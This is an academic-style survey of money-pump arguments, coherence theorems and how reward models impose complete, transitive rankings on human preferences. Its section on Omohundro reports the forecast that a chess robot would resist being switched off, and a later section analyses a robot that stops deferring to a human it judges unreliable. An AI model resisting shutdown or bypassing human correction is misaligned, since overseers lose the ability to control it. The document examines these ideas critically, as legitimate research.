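The condition is weaker than transitivity and stronger than acyclicity. The teacher's ranking satisfies it, because the teacher does not place Carol above Ann. The coffee drinker's preferences satisfy acyclicity but violate this condition, because they form a loop with one strict step.

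Suzumura consistency is attractive for two reasons. An agent's preferences satisfy it if and only if the gaps in them can be filled to make them complete and transitive without revising any existing preference. And if an agent's preferences are already complete, Suzumura consistency implies transitivity. *Money-Pump Arguments* also supports Bradley. In it, Gustafsson defends the same condition, which he calls strong acyclicity, and his arguments for it, unlike his arguments for transitivity, do not rely on completeness.

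Bradley adds that Suzumura-consistent agents are not vulnerable to money pumps. That is true of pumps that exploit a cycle, but not of all pumps. The agent in Chang's pump prefers A to A− and has no other preferences, so it is Suzumura consistent, yet its preferences permit it to trade its way from A to A−. Suzumura consistency guarantees that the agent can fill the gaps in its preferences coherently in at least one way, and the agent could avoid the loss by choosing throughout as if it had done so.

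## From a norm for people to a forecast about machines, 2007 to 2023

Philosophers built money pumps to show which preferences a rational agent may have. In 2007 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro used the same kind of example to make a prediction about machines. He reasoned that if violating the axioms of rational preference makes an agent lose something it values, a machine that can improve itself will stop violating them. Writers on AI safety developed this into the coherence argument, and some of them drew alarming conclusions from it, such as that a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off.

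### Omohundro's self-improving machines

The classical theorists started from conditions they thought a rational agent had to accept. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) doubted that an AI system with a complicated history would necessarily meet such conditions. He thought it was a much stronger argument to show that an agent is worse off if it violates them. He therefore replaced the axioms with "vulnerabilities", ways in which an agent can use up resources and gain nothing by its own standards. His main example is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so keeps driving around the bay.

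A cost does not guarantee that anything will change. Omohundro once watched a bird attack its reflection in a car bumper for hours, and it came back every day for a month. Natural selection could remove that habit only if birds met a lot of shiny bumpers, because it corrects mistakes only in situations that actually occur. A machine that can examine and rewrite its own program could also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, adds the proviso that it will remove them if this isn't too expensive. The argument then runs:

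1. An agent that cannot be described as maximising expected utility has a vulnerability.
2. A self-improving machine will look for its vulnerabilities and remove those it can afford to remove.
3. Self-improving machines will therefore come to behave as expected utility maximisers.

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, uses this conclusion to derive four "drives" that such machines would share: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. For example, a chess robot that maximises games won has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then win no more games. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, expects these tendencies in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, unless something explicitly counteracts them.

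*AI prediction case study 5*, an early critique, objected that being exploitable is not enough to drive a machine to become an expected utility maximiser, partly because real agents can only approximate one. But it accepted Omohundro's description of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a proof that anything other than an expected utility maximiser is exploitable, although the theorem doesn't mention exploitation.

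### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the risks of advanced AI, made the argument depend less on machines that rewrite themselves. His 2015 article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, published on the explanatory website Arbital, allows the optimisation to come from any source. Programmers may notice that their system spends $150 on taxis and ends up where it started. Training may reinforce policies that avoid such trips, or the system may correct itself. It's enough that a person or process detects particular losses, even if nobody is looking for irrationality as such.

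Yudkowsky also weakened the conclusion, since perfect consistency takes too much computation. Someone might ask an agent how probable a mathematical statement is, and then how probable it is that both the statement and a certain lemma are true. If the lemma suggests a proof, the agent may give the second answer a higher probability, although two things cannot be more probable together than one of them alone. Even a very capable agent might slip in this way. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore about what humans could foresee:

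1. Violations of expected utility theory correspond to dominated strategies.
2. Strong, general optimisation removes dominated strategies when a better alternative is cheap to find.
3. If humans can predict a violation, a highly capable agent can find it cheaply too, and will think it worth removing if it does noticeable damage.
4. Humans should therefore not expect to predict any large violation, and should reason about the agent as if it maximised expected utility.

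He lists several ways the forecast could fail. Some inconsistencies may be harmless and so survive. Developers might also get a powerful system by running a fixed set of algorithms with enormous computing power, without optimising the system in the relevant sense. He concludes that a safe method of development should not rest on the forecast alone.

His fullest argument linking violations to dominated strategies is Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which also appeared on LessWrong in 2019. In one example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade. Her trades don't fit any fixed exchange rate, because she gave 4 apples for each orange and then accepted only 2 and 3 apples for the oranges she traded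 away.

In another example, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires that u($1m) > 0.9u($5m). The second requires that 0.45u($5m) > 0.5u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first inequality.

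Yudkowsky shows how this can lose a person money. A coin toss decides whether the person gets nothing or whatever a switch is set to, and the switch starts at the certain million. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the toss goes well, they pay another penny to move it back. This works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. A person who foresaw moving the switch back wouldn't pay the first penny, and presumably neither would a capable machine. Gustafsson later designed a money pump that exploits agents who violate independence even if they have foresight.

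Yudkowsky acknowledges in a note that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs. He refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument.

### What could make the norms apply to a machine

A money pump gives a person with inconsistent preferences a reason to change them because that person bears the loss. When a machine has the inconsistent preferences, someone else may bear the loss. For example, a company might use a purchasing agent whose preferences among three suppliers form a cycle, and pay a fee each time the agent changes supplier. If the agent's objective takes no account of money, the fees don't affect how well it meets that objective, so they give it no reason of its own to change its preferences. Whether self-interest supports the norms therefore depends on what the objective covers.

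Even an agent that does care about the loss may have a reason to keep its cycle. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales imagines an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. To have transitive preferences, the successor must differ from the system on at least one of these three, perhaps by preferring A to C. It would then pay to get A instead of C. If the original system cares about outcomes regardless of who brings them about, it would see this as paying to make things worse. The example is awkward for Omohundro, who expected self-improving machines both to protect their goals and to remove their irrationalities, because a machine with a cycle cannot fully do both.

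Some philosophers instead defend the norms on the grounds that having preferences at all requires some consistency. If an agent's choices cycled whatever it was offered, there would be little point in saying it wanted anything. The norms would then apply to machines automatically, because a machine that violated them badly enough would have no preferences to criticise. But this doesn't support a forecast that capable machines will satisfy the norms, because such machines might not have preferences in this sense. It also supports much less than completeness and transitivity, because people successfully attribute preferences to each other despite gaps and occasional cycles.

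Consistency at each moment also does not prevent loss when people can edit the agent. Suppose developers update an agent so that it prefers X to Y in January, Z to X in February and Y to Z in March. If it starts with Y, it can pay for three swaps and end up with Y again, although its preferences contained no cycle at any one time. Bales makes a similar point about democracies, where the preferences of successive governments can form a cycle.

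The designer's purposes give a more straightforward reason to apply these norms to machines. Arbital points out that programmers would rather not have their system spend money on circular taxi rides, whether or not the system minds. Because this reason depends on the designer's purposes, it counts heavily against cyclic preferences that waste the owner's money, but less clearly against incomplete preferences, which may cost the owner nothing.

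Designers may also want something that conflicts with maximising expected utility. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that coherence arguments don't apply to systems trained to respect absolute constraints. Those arguments rely on the assumption that reward depends only on the value of outcomes, and a designer can choose a different reward. If so, a forecast about machines depends partly on what developers will decide to build.

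### What the theorems establish

Both versions of the coherence argument rest on the premise that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it is an expected utility maximiser. Writers on AI safety often attributed this claim to "coherence theorems". In 2023 Thornley reviewed the results they had cited and concluded that none of them establishes the claim.

| Result | What it establishes | Does it concern loss? | Does it assume complete preferences? |
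|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms | No | Yes |
| Savage | A similar result that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, where von Neumann and Morgenstern take them as given | No | Yes |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | A similar result for preferences over propositions, which describe ways the world might be | No | Yes |
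| Dutch book | Someone can offer an agent bets that it will accept and that guarantee it a net loss, if and only if its degrees of belief violate the probability axioms (another version covers how it updates them) | Yes | It concerns beliefs |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | No | It concerns beliefs |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule out no circumstance | Yes | Yes, and transitive ones |

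The Dutch book results do connect inconsistency with loss, but an agent could have impeccable probabilities and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Even for beliefs, the usual argument has something like completeness built in, because it assumes that the agent will buy or sell a bet at the same price. (Yudkowsky's essay grants that newcomers would probably find this assumption questionable.)

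An agent might pay at most 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a coin lands heads, sell one for no less than 60 cents, and treat tickets on tails the same way. A trader who sells it both tickets gets at most 80 cents and has to pay out $1. A trader who buys both pays at least $1.20 for a certain $1. So nobody can make a sure profit from this agent. But it has a gap in its preferences, because it will neither buy nor sell at 50 cents, and changing the price by a cent doesn't change that.

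The complete class theorem comes closest to what the coherence argument needs. This example, with invented numbers, shows how it works:

| Policy | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |
| Take a flimsy one | 2 | 7 |

Neither of the other policies beats the flimsy umbrella in both kinds of weather, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, averaging 2.5 in rain and 7.5 in dry weather against the flimsy umbrella's 2 and 7. The flimsy umbrella is therefore dominated, and no probability of rain makes it the best choice. Its expected utility is 7 − 5p, where p is the probability of rain. This is at least as good as taking the proper umbrella (5) only if p is 0.4 or less, and at least as good as taking none (10 − 10p) only if p is 0.6 or more.

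But the table starts with one number for each outcome. An agent that cannot rank staying dry against having its hands free has no such numbers, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem shows how an agent that already ranks outcomes completely should deal with uncertainty, not that the agent needs a complete ranking.

Thornley traces the mistaken claim to Omohundro, who set out to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities. Omohundro's loop around the bay supports acyclicity, but he took it to establish transitivity. The coffee drinker is a counterexample to that step. He also assumed that any transitive relation ranks every pair of options, but the person with no ranking between the egg and the album is a counterexample. Omohundro left out continuity as well. For choices under risk, he relied on a simplified version of a 1987 argument by the economist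 Jerry Green, which assumes every axiom except independence.

Critics found this verdict too harsh, because the theorems still constrain agents. One of them offered a small coherence theorem as a counterexample. Let A(v, w) be the amount an agent in situation v would pay to move to situation w, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent. Suppose nobody can make a net profit by taking the agent round a loop of situations. Then if A(w₁, w₂) and A(w₂, w₃) are both positive, A(w₃, w₁) must be negative. Otherwise the agent would pay for the first two moves and return to the start without compensation, which would be a money pump.

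The critic acknowledged that completeness is built into the function A, which gives a price for every move, but regarded this as an ordinary background assumption that any plain-English summary of a theorem leaves out. Thornley replied that the result covers only acyclicity, and that Gustafsson's money pump for full transitivity also needs completeness.

The two sides hardly disagree about the mathematics. Leaving out the completeness condition does more harm in a forecast than in a textbook, because an economist can assume completeness to get a manageable model, while someone predicting what machines will be like needs a reason to expect it. Thornley argues that money pumps give only a weak reason, because an agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also argues that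 the coherence arguments are weaker than writers on alignment have often assumed.

### Would a capable machine avoid exploitation?

Bales rebuilds the argument without relying on any coherence theorem. His version is about machines at least roughly as capable as humans at cognitive tasks, and it has three premises:

- Exploitability: a money pump can justify each of the four axioms.
- Avoidance: these machines will not be exploitable by money pumps.
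- Informativeness: knowing that they behave as expected utility maximisers would help people predict what they will do.

Bales rejects all of them, though he thinks weaker versions may survive. The exploitability argument fails, in his view, because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would always rather have B than a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Let A− be A minus a penny, and suppose the agent still prefers A− to B. It will then pay a penny to avoid any risk of C, whether 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent. This isn't a guaranteed loss, since the penny removes a real risk, though it may look like a bad bargain.

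Bales can imagine a capable machine that violates continuity, perhaps one that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. He suggests either giving up continuity or keeping it only as a simplifying assumption. Some mathematical models do without continuity, and some do without completeness too, but Bales worries that such models may rule out too little behaviour to be useful.

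He is more optimistic about completeness than Thornley is. In a note, he suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness succeeds for his purposes, because he only wants to model machines' behaviour, whereas Thornley asks whether they will actually decide by maximising expected utility. He doesn't develop the point, but his definition of preferences as dispositions to choose suggests how the argument might work. Suppose an agent has a gap between the egg and the album and avoids dominated strategies. Once it has swapped the egg for the album, it will refuse to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. An observer can describe both choices with a complete ranking that puts the album first, much as an exchange rate could describe Alice's trades if she wasted no fruit.

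This may be enough to describe what the agent has done, but it is less useful for prediction. The same agent might keep the egg next time, and the observer would then need a different ranking. A model with a gap would have allowed for both choices from the start.

The case for expecting AI systems to avoid exploitation is that developers, market selection and the systems themselves will all help make machines more competent, and that being exploitable is a form of incompetence. Bales first offers some admittedly loose evidence against it. Company boards are under strong pressure to decide well, yet many use majority voting, which can produce cycles. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The comparison is limited because companies have reasons to give several directors a vote that don't apply inside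 a machine. Bales also cites findings that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. One explanation is that a more intelligent agent draws finer distinctions and so has more preferences to keep consistent.

His main argument weighs the benefits of consistent preferences against the drawbacks. A cycle in an agent's preferences harms the agent only if it meets a series of choices that exploits the cycle. An exploiter would have to know the machine's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to. If the cycle involves a rare mineral, for example, the exploiter needs some of the mineral to trade. Anyone in that position could probably also exploit the machine by lying to it, threatening it or using better information about the stock market, and consistent preferences wouldn't protect it from any of these.

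Making a machine fully consistent also takes effort that could instead go into teaching it about finance. Maximising expected utility exactly becomes computationally intractable for an agent that distinguishes enough possible states of the world, although the agent may be able to approximate it. A machine with cyclic preferences may also have reason to leave the cycle in its successor. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites this analysis in arguing that maximising expected utility is not always the best use of limited resources.

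Bales concludes that the disadvantages plausibly outweigh the benefits, but he doesn't measure either, so this remains a judgement. He accepts the weaker claim that pressure towards competence will push machines closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. This is close to what Yudkowsky had argued, since he allowed inconsistencies to survive if they were harmless or hard to remove. The weaker claim also supports acyclicity better than completeness, because a trading system that pays to go in circles loses money where its owners can see it, whereas a system with a gap in its preferences may never lose any.

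### Utility functions over whole histories

In 2018 Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that knowing a capable machine to be an expected utility maximiser would reveal very little about it, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

Shah's construction uses utility functions over whole histories, which include everything that happens and everything the agent does, not just the final outcome. For any agent that follows a fixed rule, it assigns a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent always follows that rule and 0 to every other history. The agent then gets an expected utility of 1, the highest possible, by following its rule. Even a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility under a function that assigns 1 to histories with exactly those twitches and 0 to all others.

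Bales applies the same idea to an apparent money pump. An agent starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap that for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. In this version, refusing a trade ends the series, and the utilities are invented:

| What the agent does | What it ends up with | Utility by history | Utility by final holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the first trade | Apple | 0 | 10 |
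| Makes one trade | Banana, minus 1p | 0 | 7.99 |
| Makes two trades | Carrot, minus 2p | 0 | 8.98 |
| Makes all three trades | Apple, minus 3p | 1 | 9.97 |

If utility depends on the history, trading in a circle maximizes the agent's utility. Bales gets the same result by giving the fruits different utilities at different times. If utility depends only on final holdings, and the agent values money, then making all three trades must be worse than making none. An observer therefore has to decide which differences between outcomes count before saying that the agent has violated transitivity. The agent's preferences form a cycle only if an apple at the start and an apple at the end count as the same outcome.

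This is why Bales rejects informativeness. He argues that to get predictions out of expected utility theory, people have to restrict the utility functions a machine might have. They could do this by studying what current training methods produce, or by arguing that capable agents will tend to have fairly simple goals. A machine that assigns 1 unit of utility to every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many, would plausibly seek resources and try to survive. But most of that prediction comes from the assumption about chess. The coherence argument was attractive because it seemed to predict dangerous behaviour from almost no assumptions, and restricting the utility functions gives up that advantage.

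*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and having goals. Grace (2021) also defends a connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where goal-directed behaviour means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She replies to Shah that incoherence still creates pressure to change, because a utility function that an observer invents afterwards does not help an agent that already cares about fruit and money and keeps losing some of both.

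Two weeks later, Grace's research group, AI Impacts, published *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which concludes that advanced AI need not satisfy the axioms or have goals. But it finds some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goals, if the system is at least slightly goal-directed to begin with.

That is a reasonable position, but it leaves open how strong the pressure is and where it comes from. An agent with cyclic preferences has lost three pence by the end of the loop, but it considered each of its three swaps an improvement worth paying for. Its preferences give it no basis for acting on the loss and disregarding the improvements, or for choosing which of the three preferences to give up. A training process that scores final holdings avoids this difficulty because it gives lower scores to policies that go in circles. So the pressure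 against cycles is probably more dependable when it comes from training than from the agent. A preferential gap is harder to remove either way. An agent that never ends up with a worse version of something it gave up has no loss to notice, and training has nothing to penalise unless the score ranks the egg against the album.

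## Training objectives that assume a complete and transitive ranking, 2014 to 2026

Developers nearly always train AI systems with numerical scores, usually as rewards for outcomes, and these scores rank every pair of outcomes whether or not anyone has a view about how the two compare. Some writers defend this as the right way to instruct a machine. Others have worked out what it requires of a goal, and what happens to human preferences that don't meet those requirements.

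### The case for one ranking

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives every outcome a numerical value because rules can conflict. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. They give no clear answer for a robot police officer who sees a hitman aiming at a victim. In Hibbard's solution, the victim adds 0 to an outcome's value if dead, 0.4 if wounded and 0.8 if unhurt, while the hitman adds 0, 0.1 or 0.2. With Hibbard's illustrative probabilities, shooting the hitman has an expected value of 0.764 and not shooting has 0.36, so the robot shoots.

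Hibbard also claims that an agent needs complete and transitive preferences to choose actions at all. An agent with a gap in its preferences may have no way to decide between two actions, and an agent with a cycle in its preferences may find no action that it prefers to all the others. He makes no such claim for continuity and independence. An agent that violates those can still decide, though its decisions may change in unintuitive ways as probabilities change.

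This requires more than an agent needs in order to choose. An agent can choose any option to which it strictly prefers no other, a rule called maximality. If it has finitely many options and its preferences contain no cycles, at least one option always qualifies, because repeatedly moving to a preferred option must eventually stop. The agent may then have to pick arbitrarily among several permitted options, but Hibbard accepts this for ties, where he lets his robot flip a coin, and the robot could do the same with options it cannot rank against each other.

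His own example doesn't need a complete ranking either. In it, the victim's life counts four times as much as the hitman's, but with the same probabilities, the robot should shoot whenever the ratio is above about 1.13. A robot that left the ratio open between 1.2 and 10 would be unable to rank many outcomes, but it should still shoot.

Hibbard has a better argument against the claim that some outcomes are intrinsically incomparable. Societies compare such outcomes when they have to, for example when deciding how much to spend on someone's education or health care. He argues that if people don't give powerful AI systems a complete set of preferences, they leave the remaining choices to some non-human process. That is true if the machine makes those choices by flipping a coin, but it could instead stop and ask people. And if people have no ranking but supply one because the format requires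 it, their values don't determine those choices either.

### Imposing transitivity because people accept it

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, make a narrower case, for transitivity alone. They argue that, where possible, developers should build in principles people agree on beforehand instead of training machines to match observed behaviour, and transitivity is their leading example. Many experiments have found that people choose intransitively, sometimes in cycles, although they accept transitivity as a principle. This happens particularly when the situation keeps changing and there are many options, so Rodemann and colleagues attribute it to people losing track. A machine that copied such choices would imitate people's confusion instead of serving their interests.

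One recommended way of questioning people about their preferences cannot produce a cycle. After each answer, the questioner adds every preference that follows by transitivity, then asks only about the pairs that remain undecided. Ten options form 45 pairs, but nine answers about the right pairs can be enough to rank them all.

This procedure prevents cycles, but it also hides them. Fred, the man choosing lunch, prefers spaghetti to pizza, saltimbocca to spaghetti, and pizza to saltimbocca. Any two of these answers imply a ranking, so the interviewer never asks the third question. The dish Fred would have rejected in that question then ranks first. If the interviewer skips pizza against saltimbocca, for example, saltimbocca ranks first even though Fred prefers pizza to it. If Fred has lost track of his preferences, a consistent ranking may serve him better than a cycle, but it may not be the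 ranking he would reach on reflection. Asking all three questions and showing him the conflict would be safer.

The argument also doesn't extend to completeness. It depends on people endorsing a principle they fail to follow, and Aumann, for one, doubted completeness even as a norm.

### What a reward function requires of a goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward after each step, and training favours behaviour that collects more reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that people can think of any goal as maximising expected total reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which goals the hypothesis is true of.

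One approach treats a goal as a preference relation over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If the relation satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, it has a utility function, and a designer can define the reward for each new step as the resulting change in utility. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so computing it can require remembering the full history.

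A Markov reward depends only on the most recent step, which makes it much easier to compute. It requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for history A with an extra step t placed in front of it. In terms of utilities, the axiom says:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), and the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The discount γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and depends on the step t. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in u between them, but only by the factor γ(t). Bowling and colleagues have also written the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

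Completeness and transitivity are therefore both necessary for a goal to fit a reward function. Bowling and colleagues spend one sentence on transitivity, which they regard as part of having a coherent goal. They are more careful about completeness, acknowledging that it rules out gaps and that some theories, such as Aumann's, do without it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces their goal to obey all five axioms, and has to ask whether that is always appropriate. The theorem also relies on assumptions that link rewards to preferences over outcomes and over ways of behaving. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats alternatives to those assumptions as an open area of research.

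A goal can be complete and transitive and still fail another axiom. Suppose a household robot serves Maya and Tom and tries to maximise the sum of their benefits. Maya values a benefit half as much for each day she has to wait, while Tom doesn't mind waiting. Giving Maya 2 units today is exactly as good as giving Tom 2 units today. If the robot delays both options by a day, Maya's is worth 1 and Tom's is still worth 2, so the tie becomes a strict preference for Tom's. The fifth axiom forbids this change, because multiplying a difference of zero by any discount still gives zero. Each person's goal satisfies all five axioms, but their sum satisfies only the first four, so the robot needs a reward that depends on more than the latest step.

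Suppose a robot tries to maximize the expected benefit of whichever of two people, Maya and Tom, does worse. Giving Maya 10 and Tom nothing scores 0, and so does the reverse. Tossing a coin between these options gives each person an expected benefit of 5, so it scores 5. Under independence, a toss between two equally good options is exactly as good as either. The robot's goal violates independence, so no reward function, with or without a memory, can express the goal as an expected total. A designer who chooses a reward function therefore accepts independence as well as a complete and transitive ranking. Bowling and colleagues note that independence is closely connected to the study of agents that avoid risk or have several objectives.

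### Learning a reward from paired comparisons

Hardly anyone could write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models usually learn one from people. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward model to these picks, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. As Huang, Li and colleagues explain in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), the standard link between picks and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

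P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

An equivalent form is easier to calculate with, where P is the probability of picking A:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = r(A) − r(B)

The model predicts that annotators will pick A over B half the time if their rewards are equal, 73 per cent of the time if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. If A is 1 ahead of B and B is 1 ahead of C, A is 2 ahead of C, so the model produces a complete and transitive ranking from any set of picks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a more general version of the formula, called Boltzmann rationality, which treats people as maximisers who sometimes choose at random. Such a model has to treat anything that a single set of rewards can't express as noise.

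Suppose an annotator has a gap between A and B. Asked repeatedly, the annotator picks A over B half the time. A slightly improved version, A+, also beats B only half the time, but it beats A 95 per cent of the time. The even splits require A, B and A+ to have equal rewards. The last figure requires A+ to be ahead of A by ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94. No three numbers can do both. If the annotator makes each comparison equally often, the best compromise gives B a reward of 0, A about −0.66 and A+ about 0.66:

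| Comparison | Annotator | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 34% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |

The fitted model ranks A+ above B and B above A, although the annotator expressed neither preference. Collecting more answers to the same questions wouldn't help, because the error comes from the formula, not a shortage of data. The fitting procedure has completed the annotator's preferences, and a system that then optimises the reward strongly may act on the preferences that the procedure added.

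Disagreement among annotators can produce a cycle even when each annotator's ranking is complete and transitive. Suppose three annotators rank three answers, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-to-one majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, matching each two-thirds majority requires a reward difference of ln 2, or about 0.69, so r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) would have to sum to about 2.08. But these differences always sum to zero. Since each answer wins exactly half of its comparisons, the best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair.

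The resulting reward model assigns the answers equal rewards, although no annotator is indifferent between any two of them. A developer who saw only the rewards couldn't tell this group from three people who found the answers equally good. The two cases call for different responses, because any answer will satisfy people who are indifferent, while here two of the three annotators prefer some other answer to whichever one is chosen.

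### A consistent person who looks unreliable

Forcing a person to choose between options also affects how much a machine relies on that person's judgment. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* studies a robot that can carry out an action it has proposed, drop it or defer to a human, who may accept the proposal or switch the robot off. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility, which it has to learn from the human's earlier comparisons.

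Deferring to the human makes sense for the robot if the human may know something it doesn't, but not if the robot is certain what the human values and expects some of the human's decisions to be mistakes. If the proposal is worth 10 to the human, doing nothing is worth 9, and the human wrongly rejects such proposals one time in five, then deferring yields 9.8 on average, while going ahead without asking yields 10.

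Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon prove in this paper that a human can look mistaken in this way without making any mistakes. They consider someone who judges options on two scales and has no fixed exchange rate between them. When forced to choose, this person combines the scales with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. The egg scored 10 on the first scale and 4 on the second, the album scored 4 and 10, and the egg with a dollar scored 11 and 5. If the weight on the first scale averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the person picks the egg over the album half the time. They pick the egg with a dollar over the album about 80 per cent of the time, and over the plain egg every time.

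For weights that don't vary much, Benavoli and colleagues derive an approximate formula:

P(x over y) ≈ Φ(D / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|))

D is how far x is ahead of y at the average weight, and d₁ and d₂ are how far it is ahead on each scale. τ is the standard deviation of the weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability. A standard model of a person with one scale and unsteady judgement has the same form. The main difference is that here the apparent error depends on the pair. It is large when the scales favour different options, and it disappears when x is ahead by the same amount on both.

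The robot sees someone reverse their own choices and judges them unreliable. If it is also certain of their values, it never defers to them. The paper concludes that the way developers now collect preference data is "flawed from the start". The proof supports a narrower claim, because it assumes that the robot is certain of the person's values. A robot that tracks its own uncertainty may still defer to the same person.

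The proposed remedy lets people say that two options are incomparable and has the robot learn both scales. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is then never dominated by acting alone or doing nothing. This permits the robot to defer but doesn't require it, since the robot may not rank deferring against acting.

### Modelling the cycles

Huang and colleagues keep the forced choices but change the formula. Their model gives each answer a reward, as Bradley–Terry does, and also a position in a space with two or more dimensions. The score for A against B has two parts:

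s(A, B) = [r(A) − r(B)] + c(A, B)

The probability of picking A depends on s in the same way it previously depended on the difference in reward. The extra term, c, changes sign when A and B swap places. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle, and c is proportional to the sine of the angle from A to B. Suppose A, B and C are equally spaced around the circle and have equal rewards. The sine of 120 degrees is about 0.87, so with a multiplier of 0.8 each answer scores about 0.69 against the next, which reproduces the two-thirds majorities.

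This decomposition can also reproduce the choices of the annotator with a gap. If A+, B and A have rewards of 0.98, 0 and −0.98, and a cycle adds 0.98 to A+ against A, to A against B, and to B against A+, the scores for those three pairs are 2.94, 0 and 0, as required. But the annotator only prefers A+ to A and has no ranking between B and either of them, so there is no cycle in the annotator's preferences. The model can therefore match people's choices without showing the reasons for them, and a large cyclic part isn't evidence that anyone's preferences are cyclic.

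An earlier model used only the positions. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of dimensions, there are some cycles for which such a model cannot represent another answer that beats every member. Adding a separate reward to the positions solves this, because a high enough reward outweighs any contribution from the cyclic part. In a test on artificial data with three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all, both models learned the winner first and then the cycle, but the combined model learned faster and ended up more accurate.

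On ordinary data the gains were small. The researchers trained each kind of preference model on the same set of paired comparisons and tested it on RewardBench 2, where a model has to find the best of several answers. These are the average percentages, with the best version of each kind:

| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
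| Positions only | 56.40 | 70.08 |
| Rewards and positions | 57.63 | 70.95 |

With Llama, removing individual technical constraints from the model changed the average by between -0.97 and +0.58 points, so an advantage of 0.85 is weak evidence. Most of the benchmark also consists of questions with right answers, and ranking answers by correctness doesn't produce cycles. The improvement may come from a more flexible model rather than from cycles in the comparisons. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the positions in their trained model were off-centre, which suggests that the cyclic part had picked up some of the ordinary ranking.

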